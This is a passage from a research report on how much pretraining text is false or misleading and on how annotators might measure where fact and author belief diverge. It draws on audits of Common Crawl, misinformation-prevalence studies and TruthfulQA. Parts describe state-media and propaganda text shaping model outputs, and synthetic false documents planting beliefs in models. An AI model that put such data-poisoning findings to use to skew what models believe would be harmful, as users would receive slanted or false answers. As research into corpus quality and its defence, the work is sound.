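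The claims an audit can't settle can greatly affect the error rate. Suppose that an audit of 1,000 claims finds evidence on 700 and shows that 35 of those are false. Reporting an error rate of 5 percent assumes that the other 300 claims are false equally often. If all 300 were true, the rate would be 3.5 percent, and if all were false it would be 33.5 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but readers given only the 5 percent figure wouldn't know how many claims were left unsettled.

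We can't easily tell which way the unsettled claims would move the rate. A blogger who writes that the ferry left at ten past nine was probably on board, so the claim is likely right even though no database records it. An anonymous rumour about a local business is just as hard to check but much less trustworthy. A careful audit would report the shares of true, false and unsettled claims separately for each kind of document. Tokens in unsettled claims can still count toward the fact-sensitive share.

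Auditors can also wrongly count outdated claims as false. A page from 2015 that correctly named the prime minister may be out of date now, but its author made no mistake. Auditors should check the page against the facts on the day it was written, because those are the facts that could have helped to predict it.

### Ratings for web domains

Source-level audits start from lists of rated sites, and these lists cover very little of the web. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) mapped the links between websites in the December 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. The raw map has 132.5 million domains, of which 45 million remained after removing those with three or fewer links. The paper then added credibility scores from a collection that combines the ratings of six expert sources, including media organisations and fact-checkers. That collection covers only about 11,500 domains, or at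 most 0.03 percent of the 45 million.

Kondrup and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the credibility scores, from 0 to 1, of rated sites it hadn't seen. Guessing the average score for every site gave an average error of 0.167. A model that used text from the site reduced this to 0.137, and the best model that used only links reduced it to 0.129. Text and links therefore both carry some information about a site's credibility, but the predictions are too rough to sort 45 million domains into reliable and unreliable ones. The rated sites may also differ from the rest. One of the main sources of ratings covers media outlets, and its standards may not suit a furniture shop or a travel blog.

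*CrediBench* therefore provides a map and a method for rating sites, but doesn't estimate how much of the text is unreliable. That estimate would also require counting tokens instead of domains, because domains vary in size. In the December snapshot, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 20,000 documents, while some domains have only one.

### Propaganda in the crawl

Other source-level audits look for particular publishers. In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl. It deals mainly with the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish on a huge scale. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

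That is rapid growth, but the total is still tiny. A single monthly crawl contains around two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in one crawl, they would be one page in 50,000. They are about one in six million of the archive's full 250 billion pages. The count leaves out the network's sites in other languages, where the network could make up a larger share of the available text.

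A page can also be in the archive without a developer having trained on it. To test this, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether it continued them word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

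A Chinese operation called Glassbridge failed because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda pages in this way because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Its conclusion that they will almost certainly skew future models is therefore a prediction.

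In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger share of state material in Chinese text. They compared the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set drawn from Common Crawl, with two collections of state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts, and the other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches approved political content.

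The comparison was based on shared five-word sequences. The study's companion web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, gives the threshold as a similarity of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, met it, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent and was highest for those that mention meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The share for documents about football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

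Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. A list of state-run websites would have missed most of the text because other sites had copied or quoted it. Some of those sites may have quoted the scripts without endorsing them. The researchers expect their count to be too low overall, since they had examples of only some of the ways the state influences the media.

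Neither audit measures falsehood. A scripted article may correctly report when a party congress opened, who spoke and what they said, and still mislead readers by leaving out criticism. Some of its claims will be false, some will be true, and many will be praise that nobody could check. The 1.64 percent is therefore a share of documents with a particular origin, and we can't convert it into an error rate without checking the claims in those documents. When a familiar official line contradicts the facts, repeating it adds to the divergence share but not to the truth-decided share, as with the 10 percent figure in the memory-course advertisement.

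### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues also tested how such text affects a model. They further trained Llama 2 13b, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this separately with scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, and ordinary pages from CulturaX. They then gave each version standard English-language post-training, asked it 144 questions about China, and compared its answers with those of a model that had skipped the additional Chinese training.

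After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the government in almost 80 percent of comparisons. All three sets of documents had some effect, but scripted news had the largest. For example, the original model and the one trained on CulturaX pages both answered that China is an autocracy, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and called the system a "people's democracy".

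Because the other state news covered similar events, the stronger effect of scripted news seems to come from how it presents them. The experiment differs from commercial training in that its additional documents came all at once, at the end, whereas state media in a real corpus is mixed with everything else. The researchers say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles what companies do. They also measured whether answers became more favourable, but not whether they became less accurate.

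Commercial systems showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 other countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language where the press was less free. These comparisons can't isolate state media as the cause, since Chinese writing without state influence might also be more favourable to China than English writing is.

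The audits of commercial systems used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later reported that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper. The newer models also complete ordinary web phrases more often, so part of the increase may come from better memorization.

### Which sites keep crawlers out

The mix of sources in a corpus also depends on which sites allow crawlers to copy them. A site can use a robots.txt file to ask some or all crawlers to stay away, though a crawler can ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI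 crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named 0.77.

Reputable sites added more restrictions over the study's six snapshots, which run from September 2023 to May 2025. Some sites go further and refuse requests from particular crawlers. The study found that 16.9 percent of reputable sites and 9.8 percent of misinformation sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way, a much smaller gap than for the restrictions. The Pravda network, by contrast, makes its pages easy to collect. Its robots.txt file and site map help crawlers find its articles, according to DFRLab.

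As a rough calculation, suppose that 5 percent of the news pages on the web come from misinformation sites and that a crawler obeys every restriction. If it loses 60 percent of the reputable pages and 9.1 percent of the misinformation pages, 38 reputable pages and about 4.5 misinformation pages remain out of every 100. The restrictions alone would raise the misinformation share of the news it collects from 5 to nearly 11 percent.

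The real effect is probably smaller. A site that blocks one AI crawler may allow another, and the 60 percent figure counts sites, which differ greatly in size. Older snapshots still contain pages from before the restrictions, and a developer may pay publishers for their articles. News also makes up only 9 percent of the tokens in the cleaned crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted, so doubling the misinformation share of news from 5 to 10 percent would change less than half a percent of that corpus.

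## What studies of misinformation prevalence add

Researchers who study social media have tried to measure how much of what people see online is false or misleading. Their results range from a quarter of the views on one platform to 0.15 percent of the time people spend on all media. These studies count views or minutes instead of tokens, and much of what they cover never reaches a crawl, so neither figure is an error rate for a corpus. With corrections, the figures can suggest how high the error rate might be on a few contested subjects. That is useful because mistakes on those subjects are often widely shared, and audits of the crawl itself are weakest on shared mistakes.

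### Two measurements of six platforms

The high figures come from SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. It covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* reports the first wave of measurements, from March and April 2025, and *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* reports the second, from October 2025.

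The team searched the platforms for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants". The other half were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers tested these beforehand and dropped any whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. Only LinkedIn supplied a random sample of its posts, so its results may not be strictly comparable with those from the other platforms.

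The October data contained about 3.3 million posts, from which a language model filtered out off-topic material. The team then drew a sample in which a post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so the result is an exposure-weighted prevalence.

Professional fact-checkers labelled about 500 posts per platform and country. A second fact-checker independently labelled a fifth of them, and in October the two agreed 85 percent of the time. The team then calculated

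prevalence = misinformation / (misinformation + credible + unverifiable)

A post counts as misinformation if it states or clearly implies a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm. Unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The table gives the results with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Platform | March–April 2025 (%) | October 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2 (17.7–22.6) | 25.0 (22.6–27.5) |
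| Facebook | 13.4 (11.5–15.4) | 14.9 (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5 (6.9–10.2) | 12.3 (10.6–13.9) |
| X | 10.6 (9.0–12.2) | 10.6 (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | 8.0 (6.4–9.4) | 7.7 (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3 (1.3–3.2) | 1.0 (0.5–1.5) |

These averages hide large differences between countries. In October the figure for TikTok was about 39 percent in France and 17 percent in Spain.

The intervals also don't account for the choice of keywords. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first wave by repeatedly drawing new keyword lists from the original one, so that some keywords dropped out and others counted more than once. The interval for TikTok widened from 17.9–22.6 percent to 12.6–25.5 percent, and the interval for Slovak posts on all platforms widened from 6.5–8.8 percent to 4.5–16.7 percent.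 Even these wider intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because redrawing a list that fact-checkers wrote with misinformation in mind can't show what a list of everyday words about health or politics would have found.

Health accounted for 42.8 percent of the misinformation posts in October, and for about 80 percent of those on Instagram. The most common message was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. To work out what share of health posts were misleading, one would also need to know how many of the credible and unverifiable posts were about health.

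### The same minutes over four denominators

The low figures come from studies that start with everything people watch and read. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) combined panels that tracked Americans' television, desktop and mobile use from 2016 to 2018. They counted time on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as sources of fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan news. They also estimated how long people saw headlines from such sites in search results and social media feeds.

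The average American adult spent 460 minutes a day on media, and fake news took up 0.15 percent of that, or about 41 seconds. No television station met the definition of fake news, so all 41 seconds were online. The share depends heavily on whether those seconds are divided by all media time or by a smaller total, such as time spent online.

| Denominator | Minutes per day | Share that is fake news (%) |
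|---|---|---|
| All television and online media | 460 | 0.15 |
| All online media | 227 | 0.3 |
| All news, including television | 64 | 1 |
| Online news | 9.7 | 7 |

The shares for online media and online news are calculated here from the published minutes. The highest share is almost 50 times the lowest, although the amount of fake news is the same in every row.

Later work gives similar numbers. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which untrustworthy sites received 5.9 percent of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and between 0.1 and 4.4 percent of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French review of the same literature, reports similar findings from most studies, for social networks as well as websites. *Inattention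 and Differential Exposure* (Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues) reports that heavily skewed online information diets were rare around the 2020 and 2022 American elections, though this finding describes people's habits, not how much of what they saw was false.

### How 25 percent and 0.15 percent can both be right

Researchers still disagree about how big the misinformation problem is, as Scientific American's *Combating misinformation runs deeper than swatting away fake news* describes. Much of the gap between the two figures here comes from topic selection. Suppose someone spends 460 minutes a day on media, including 30 on TikTok. If a tenth of the TikTok time goes to the five SIMODS subjects and a quarter of that is misleading, the person sees 45 seconds of misleading video a day. That is 25 percent of the TikTok time spent on those subjects and 0.16 percent of all media time.

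The two kinds of study would not count the same 45 seconds. Allen and colleagues labelled whole websites, so a TikTok video by an individual falls outside their list of 98 sites. They acknowledge that their method misses social media posts that don't link to a listed site, as well as false stories from generally reliable publishers. It also counts accurate articles on listed sites as fake news. SIMODS labelled individual posts, which avoids these errors, but its fact-checkers could label only about 12,000 posts per wave.

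Even a label on a single post doesn't show how much of the post is false. A ten-minute video with one dangerous claim about vaccines counts as misinformation, however many of its other statements are true. The label also covers misleading claims, and the published figures don't separate these from false ones. A video might imply that a vaccine caused a death that merely followed vaccination. The date and place it gives could still be correct, and someone who knew the facts would find the words stating them easier to predict.

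SIMODS keeps a separate "borderline" category for posts that feed a misleading narrative without necessarily containing an outright falsehood. The October totals for TikTok imply that about 19 percent of all posts on the chosen subjects were misinformation, 20 percent were borderline and 4 or 5 percent were abusive. Counting borderline posts as misleading would roughly double the misinformation figure for TikTok.

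Neither kind of study, however, counts harmless mistakes. A historian's mistake about the year a town bridge was built, for example, causes no public harm and doesn't come from a fake news site. A corpus can therefore contain many false claims that neither kind of study would detect.

### From a share of views to a share of tokens

To apply a platform figure to a corpus, one has to estimate four quantities:

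false fact-bearing tokens = T × M × W × D

T is the share of the corpus's tokens that are about the subject, and M is the share of those tokens that are on pages with a misleading claim. W is the share of claims on such pages that are false, and D is the share of tokens that are fact-bearing. The SIMODS figures are relevant only to M, and they need several corrections first.

The simplest correction is to add the borderline and abusive posts back to the total, since a crawl also contains pages like these. For TikTok in October, this lowers the figure from 25 percent to about 19 percent.

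The next step is to undo the weighting by views, because a crawl counts a page once however many people read it. The evidence on the effect of this weighting is partial. Science Feedback found that accounts that repeatedly share misinformation got about five times as many views per post per follower as credible accounts on YouTube and X, and twice as many on TikTok. But credible accounts had between three and five times as many followers on average in the first wave. Combining these averages suggests that a post from a low-credibility account gets about 1.6 times as many views as one from a credible account on YouTube, about the same number on X, and half as many on TikTok. These estimates are crude, and they compare accounts instead of true and false posts. Still, they suggest that weighting by views does not necessarily inflate the share of misinformation, and may reduce it on TikTok.

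Exposure figures could also overstate or understate a website's share of a crawl. Budak and colleagues cite a finding that 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious sites around the 2016 election. A site with few readers and a huge output, like those in the Pravda network, makes up a larger share of a crawl than of what people see.

Any estimate of how much the choice of keywords raised the figures would be a guess. The closest evidence is about a different kind of selection, and comes from a study of American Facebook users that Budak and colleagues describe. Fake news sites received 2.5 percent of clicks in representative data, but 7.0 percent when the data included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times. Choosing keywords partly for their association with misinformation, as the fact-checkers did, could have a similar effect.

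The correction from platforms to web pages is the least certain. TikTok and YouTube consist of video, and a crawler that saves a page's text gets the title and description but usually not what the speaker says. Much of Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn is visible only to people who log in. Most of the posts SIMODS labelled are therefore probably absent from a text crawl, unless a developer adds transcripts or buys access. The platform figures are only a proxy for web pages on the same subjects, which include hospital sites and newspapers as well as supplement shops and conspiracy blogs. The posts were also mostly in French, Spanish, Polish and Slovak, while the crawl in this estimate is in English.

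Researchers know more about the other quantities, except W. Wettig and colleagues put health at 6.5 percent of the tokens in their cleaned crawl, which gives T for that subject. The annotated sample of FineWeb-Edu suggests D is roughly 4 to 9 percent, although health pages may differ. The table shows a high and a low case for health. The calculation is this report's own and starts from TikTok because that platform had the highest figure.

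| Step | Basis | High case | Result (%) | Low case | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, October 2025 | Measured | | 25 | | 25 |
| Put back borderline and abusive posts | Published totals | | 19 | | 19 |
| Undo weighting by views | Crude estimates | No change | 19 | No change | 19 |
| Undo choice of keywords | Guess | No change | 19 | Halve | 9.5 |
| Move from platform to web pages | Guess | No change | 19 | Halve | 4.7 |
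| Multiply by health's share of tokens | Measured | 6.5% | 1.2 | 6.5% | 0.3 |
| Keep only the false claims | Guess | All are false | 1.2 | A third are false | 0.1 |
| Keep only fact-bearing tokens | Rough estimate | 9% | 0.11 | 4% | 0.004 |

About one token in 900 in the whole corpus is a fact-bearing token in a false or misleading health claim in the high case, and about one in 24,000 in the low case. Three of the steps that separate the two cases are guesses, which together account for a factor of 12. Labelling a few hundred random health pages from a crawl, claim by claim, would replace all three guesses with measurements and be more informative than another study of misinformation on TikTok.

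### Which figures can serve as upper limits

TikTok's 25 percent is a reasonable upper limit on the share of web pages about health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics that contain a misleading claim. A higher rate is possible. TikTok's rate in France was 39 percent, and the rate for health alone could exceed the average for the five subjects. But for an entire English crawl to exceed 25 percent on these subjects, its ordinary pages would have to contain misleading claims more often than widely viewed TikTok videos found with keywords that favoured misinformation. The limit applies to pages, and the share of claims on them that are false should be much lower.

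For news, the better starting point is the share of online news that comes from untrustworthy sites, which was 6 or 7 percent in the American studies. Reputable publishers block AI crawlers more often than untrustworthy sites do, and by the earlier calculation, this could roughly double the share in a crawl. News articles make up 9 percent of the cleaned crawl's tokens. If 14 percent of that news came from untrustworthy sites, those sites would supply about 1.3 percent of all tokens, though many of the claims in their articles would still be true.

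The 0.15 percent from the media-diet research is not an upper limit for any part of a corpus, because most of its denominator is entertainment, television and other material that a text crawl doesn't contain, and its numerator covers only 98 sites.

Most of the crawl lies outside both kinds of study. Fact-checkers in the SIMODS project excluded sports news, recipes without health claims, celebrity gossip and personal anecdotes as irrelevant. Personal blogs and product pages, which together make up about a third of the tokens, are full of such material. For details such as ferry times, stool heights and the opening dates of bridges, the only usable error rates come from checking claims one by one, as Semnani and colleagues did for Wikipedia.

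## Where the fact and the author's belief predict different words

A corpus's error rate doesn't determine its divergence share. A mistyped date raises the error rate but not the divergence share, because nobody would have expected the wrong date. A blogger who correctly contradicts a popular myth may raise the divergence share without adding an error, if only someone who knew the truth would have predicted her words.

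To get from one figure to the other, one can sample claims and, at each fact-bearing token, compare the word that fits the facts with the word a reader would expect from the claim's author. The claims then fall into five cases.

### Five kinds of claim

On most ordinary matters, the author and the public are both right. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds where a model's words occur in its training data. In one example, a model connects Seattle's Space Needle with the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds the same phrase in the training data. The fact and the author's belief both predict "1962", so learning to predict this token doesn't require a model to separate truth from belief.

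The guesses differ when the author holds a common misconception. One question in *TruthfulQA* is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which the benchmark counts as false. Suppose a blogger holds this misconception and writes "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." Someone who expects the popular belief correctly predicts "causes", while someone who goes by the evidence predicts "doesn't". The token "causes" therefore belongs to the divergence share but not to the truth-decided share.

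An informed author may instead contradict the popular belief. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Mercury orbits the Sun in about 88 Earth days, but about 176 pass between one sunrise and the next. On a general trivia page, most readers would expect "shorter", and only knowing the truth would lead someone to predict "longer", so the token is truth-decided. In an astronomy textbook, the token isn't truth-decided, because readers expect the writer to know the fact.

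Neither the fact nor the author's belief predicts an individual slip, such as the Wikipedia table that dates a title of François de Bourbon-Montpensier to 1492 instead of 1515. Some slips are partly predictable, though. This one gives the year of his birth, which may well appear nearby. The more regular a slip is, the more it resembles a misconception. In one experiment, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed only the method of choosing among them for the training text. When models could learn the pattern behind the choice, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 5 percentage points above an even split to 7 below.

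The remaining case is a claim that nobody has written down before but that the author can work out or look up. *TruthfulQA* mentions that GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. A careful author will write the right answer, 152,643, and a model that can multiply will predict it. If an author copies a bridge's opening year from a paper ledger, knowing the year would also help a model predict the text, but the model can't derive the year from other text.

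An old claim is easy to mistake for a new one. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model solved a competition problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, but the same line appears word for word in the model's post-training data. Researchers should therefore search the corpus before deciding that a claim is new.

New questions can also have a predictable wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle that Wen and colleagues use, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. If someone changes the prices, there may be no page that gives the new answer, but a reader can still predict the usual mistake. That wrong answer belongs with the misconceptions if the author believes it, and with the informed contradictions if not.

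### Matters that no author knew

Before a Soviet probe photographed the far side of the Moon in 1959, people could only guess what it looked like. Their beliefs carried almost no information about the details, so knowing those details wouldn't have helped anyone predict what people wrote. In the notation used earlier, I(X; F | C) is zero because the chain from F to B is broken.

Some authors will guess right. If 1,000 authors choose between two answers and 300 pick the less popular one, which happens to be true, a simple count would give 300 truth-decided tokens. But those authors would have written the same words if the other answer had been true. Learning the truth about such questions can't help a predictor, because on average authors' guesses don't depend on it. These tokens need their own category, or lucky guesses will inflate the truth-decided share.

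Forecasts fall in between. Reporters on the eve of an election don't know the result, but they have seen polls, so their expectations correlate with it. The weaker the correlation, the less the result helps predict their articles.

Krestnikov remarks that "models compress text, not reality". Learning to predict text does not directly train a model to represent a fact that has not affected any author's beliefs and that nobody can derive or measure. This limiting case matters for Burns's hope that a model might represent answers no human knows.

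### Filling in three columns

For each fact-bearing token in the sample, annotators record the most common answer, the verified answer and the token the author wrote. Ideally, one annotator sees only the text before the token and records what most authors of such a page would write next. Another checks the evidence available when the author wrote the page, without seeing what the author wrote. They add the author's token last.

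The table applies this to the examples above. Its entries for the common answer are judgements, not counts.

| Claim | Most common answer | Verified answer | Author wrote | Guess that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the fair linked to the Space Needle | 1962 | 1962 | 1962 | Both |
| "Cracking your knuckles ..." | causes arthritis | doesn't cause arthritis | causes arthritis | Common answer |
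| A day on Mercury, compared with its year | shorter | longer | longer | Verified answer |
| Year of the French nobleman's title | 1515 | 1515 | 1492 | Neither |
| 1,241 × 123 | none | 152,643 | 152,643 | Verified answer, if the predictor can multiply |

Only the first token where the versions differ should count as truth-decided. The two sentences about knuckles first differ at "causes" and "doesn't". A reader who has already seen "doesn't" can easily guess "cause arthritis", whatever they believe. A long article that corrects a myth may therefore contain only a handful of truth-decided tokens.

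Suppose the sample has N fact-bearing tokens. Let D be the number for which the common and verified answers differ, and T the number of those for which the author wrote the verified answer. If fact-bearing tokens make up a fraction b of the corpus, then

divergence share = b × D / N

truth-decided share = b × T / N

If all three columns differ, the token adds to D but not to T. Tokens with no common answer need a separate count. They can be fact-sensitive, but the truth and the expected belief differ only if readers would expect a particular wrong answer.

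Annotators' mistakes affect the shares D and T differently. For a token on which everyone is right, an annotator's mistake in checking the evidence makes the token look like a shared misconception and adds to D. A mistake in judging the common answer makes it look like an informed contradiction and adds to both D and T. Among 10,000 such tokens, a one percent error rate in the common-answer column would cause 100 to be wrongly counted as truth-decided, and these could easily outnumber the real ones.

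The verified column can also contain errors. In *TruthfulQA*, an outside reviewer was given one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the paper's labels on 7 percent of them. Some of these disagreements may have been the reviewer's own mistakes, according to the paper, but subjects with many myths are harder to check than dates.

The sample also has to be large. If one fact-bearing token in 1,000 is truth-decided, a sample of 3,000 will contain three truth-decided tokens on average. Finding three would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Annotators could save work by sampling more heavily from subjects with many misconceptions, such as health, and reweighting the results to match the corpus.

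### How context changes the expected answer

The expected belief depends on who seems to be writing, so the most common answer across the whole web is only a starting point. Suppose a tenth of those who write on the subject know that Mercury's day is longer than its year. With no other clues, a reader should expect "shorter". But if the page has a table of orbital periods, and such tables are 20 times as common on pages by people who know, the odds that the author knows rise from 1:9 to 20:9. The probability of "longer" is now about 69 percent, so it becomes the expected answer and the token is no longer truth-decided.

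More generally, if a fraction p of authors are informed, the expected answer changes once the clues favour an informed author by a factor of more than

(1 − p) / p

which is 9 in this example. The rarer the knowledge, the stronger the clues have to be.

Writers often give strong clues about which answer will follow. Readers expect the less popular answer after "Contrary to popular belief". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) uses a prompt about a Professor Smith whose instructions are to research each claim "without falling prey to any common myths". A reader who knows the myth and its usual correction will expect the correction after such an opening.

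A question alone can help predict whether a model will answer it truthfully. Joshi and colleagues gave *TruthfulQA*'s questions to Alpaca, a model from 2023, and trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from the model's internal activity before it began to answer. The classifier's weighted F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was better than guessing and peaked at about 65 percent once the model had processed the whole question. Joshi and colleagues think the signal may come from the question's style or from a false assumption in it.

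Style can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting versions of the same facts and found that they favoured versions in formal, correctly spelled text. The models seemed to favour a feature when texts with that feature tended to agree with the majority of the data, and the researchers could create or remove such preferences by changing how often those texts agreed. Formal writing is therefore a useful clue to the truth only where most formal texts are right.

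Most pages that correct a myth probably make this clear in the title or opening words, and from then on the context predicts the correction. An annotator who ignores these clues will count too many tokens as depending on whether a claim is true. The tokens that do depend on it are mostly in passing remarks by people whose knowledge the page hasn't yet revealed.

### Counting rival versions of a claim

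Annotators who know the truth may misjudge what other people write, so it helps to count how often a phrase appears in the training text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that does this for any phrase. It keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the software only has to find the first and last to count them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

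The researchers indexed four open collections, including C4 and Dolma, with about 5 trillion tokens in total. Users can search for combinations of phrases, such as documents that contain "knuckles" and either "arthritis" or "joint pain". To find the most common date given for an event, one would search for the same sentence with each year in turn and compare the counts.

Measuring how often authors are wrong requires adding up all the false versions of a claim. When errors are scattered across many versions, counting only one makes the truth look more common than it is, as happened when Krestnikov compared the correct solution with a single wrong one.

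The engine can also suggest a common answer automatically. It finds the longest stretch of text leading up to a token that also appears in the corpus, and reports which tokens follow that stretch there. In a test on human writing, this method gave the author's token a probability above one half 47 percent of the time, and more than 75 percent of the time where at least 15 preceding tokens matched. However, Liu and colleagues found that the method is not very good at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name, probably because it uses too little of the context. After "was born in", for instance, most matches will be about other people. The method is therefore weakest on the tokens this estimate needs.

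Counting the pages that contain a myth can overstate its support, because the count includes pages that quote the myth to refute it. For example, the phrase "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" also occurs in "It's a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." Suppose, with invented figures, that a search finds this phrase on 1,000 pages and a phrase for the correct claim on 400 others. The myth appears to have 71 percent of the pages. If a random sample of the 1,000 shows that 60 percent refute the myth, then only 400 pages assert it and 1,000 reject it, so its real share is 29 percent and the correct claim is the more common one.

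Someone therefore has to read the matches in context. *OLMoTrace* makes this easier because it searches all of an open model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, and shows the text around each match. It retrieves at most ten documents per phrase, which is enough to notice the problem but not to measure it. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't support a claim or show that the document caused the model's output.

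In the three columns, a refutation counts as a correct claim because the author rejects the myth, but its effect on a model is less clear. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on artificial documents that contained false claims, with added notices that the documents were false. When asked, the models easily recognised that the documents were false, but training on them could still increase the models' belief in the claims. The notices clearly weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. Unlike an article that argues against a myth, these documents presented the claims at length under a warning. Still, a quoted myth may affect a model more than counting the refutation as a correct claim suggests.

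Exact searches also miss reworded claims. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested *OLMoTrace* on code after renaming variables. *OLMoTrace* did well on seven-token pieces but fell behind a rival method on pieces longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted the match. Similarly, *BenchMarker* (2026) tried to detect test questions that had leaked into training data and found that exact matches from infini-gram agreed poorly with human judgements. Prose allows even more rewording than code, so a search would need to cover many phrasings of each claim, and a myth with a fixed slogan would be easier to find than its correction.

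*DYNAMICQA* (2024) points out that a corpus can contain several answers to one question because the facts changed over time. Conflicting answers therefore don't always mean that someone was wrong, and counts of them need to take dates into account.

No one appears to have published a count of how often the true and false versions of common misconceptions occur in training text. The closest work, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), estimated how often known facts occur in a training corpus and found that models recall the frequent ones more reliably. Which version of a claim is more common therefore matters, but the study didn't count popular errors.

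One could instead ask a language model how common a statement is. In an exploratory analysis, *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that statements with a higher elicited frequency were less likely to be labelled false. However, an elicited frequency is not a count, and if a model's judgements of truth and frequency are entangled, it can't fill in those two columns independently.

### What TruthfulQA showed, and what has changed

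Without such counts, the best-known evidence that misconceptions in text affect models has come from testing the models. *TruthfulQA* has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and superstitions. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and dropped those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model first.

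The best model in 2021, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

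To test whether the questions were confusingly worded, the researchers changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. When the researchers reworded the original questions without changing their meaning, the scores barely changed. Both results suggest that the larger models had learned the misconceptions from text.

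A model can repeat a misconception even when it could give the right answer. Joshi and colleagues further trained Alpaca on truthful answers to most of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58 percent of its answers truthful, up from 32 percent. Training on ordinary trivia instead lowered the figure to 15 percent. The training examples didn't contain the test answers, so the model probably already knew many of them and had learned to answer like a better-informed author.

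Later models do much better. In 2025 the benchmark's creators replaced its multiple-choice test with one that offers a correct answer and a common wrong one. Their post, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested but long since superseded, was probably close to human performance. Larger models no longer do worse, even among base models. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement.

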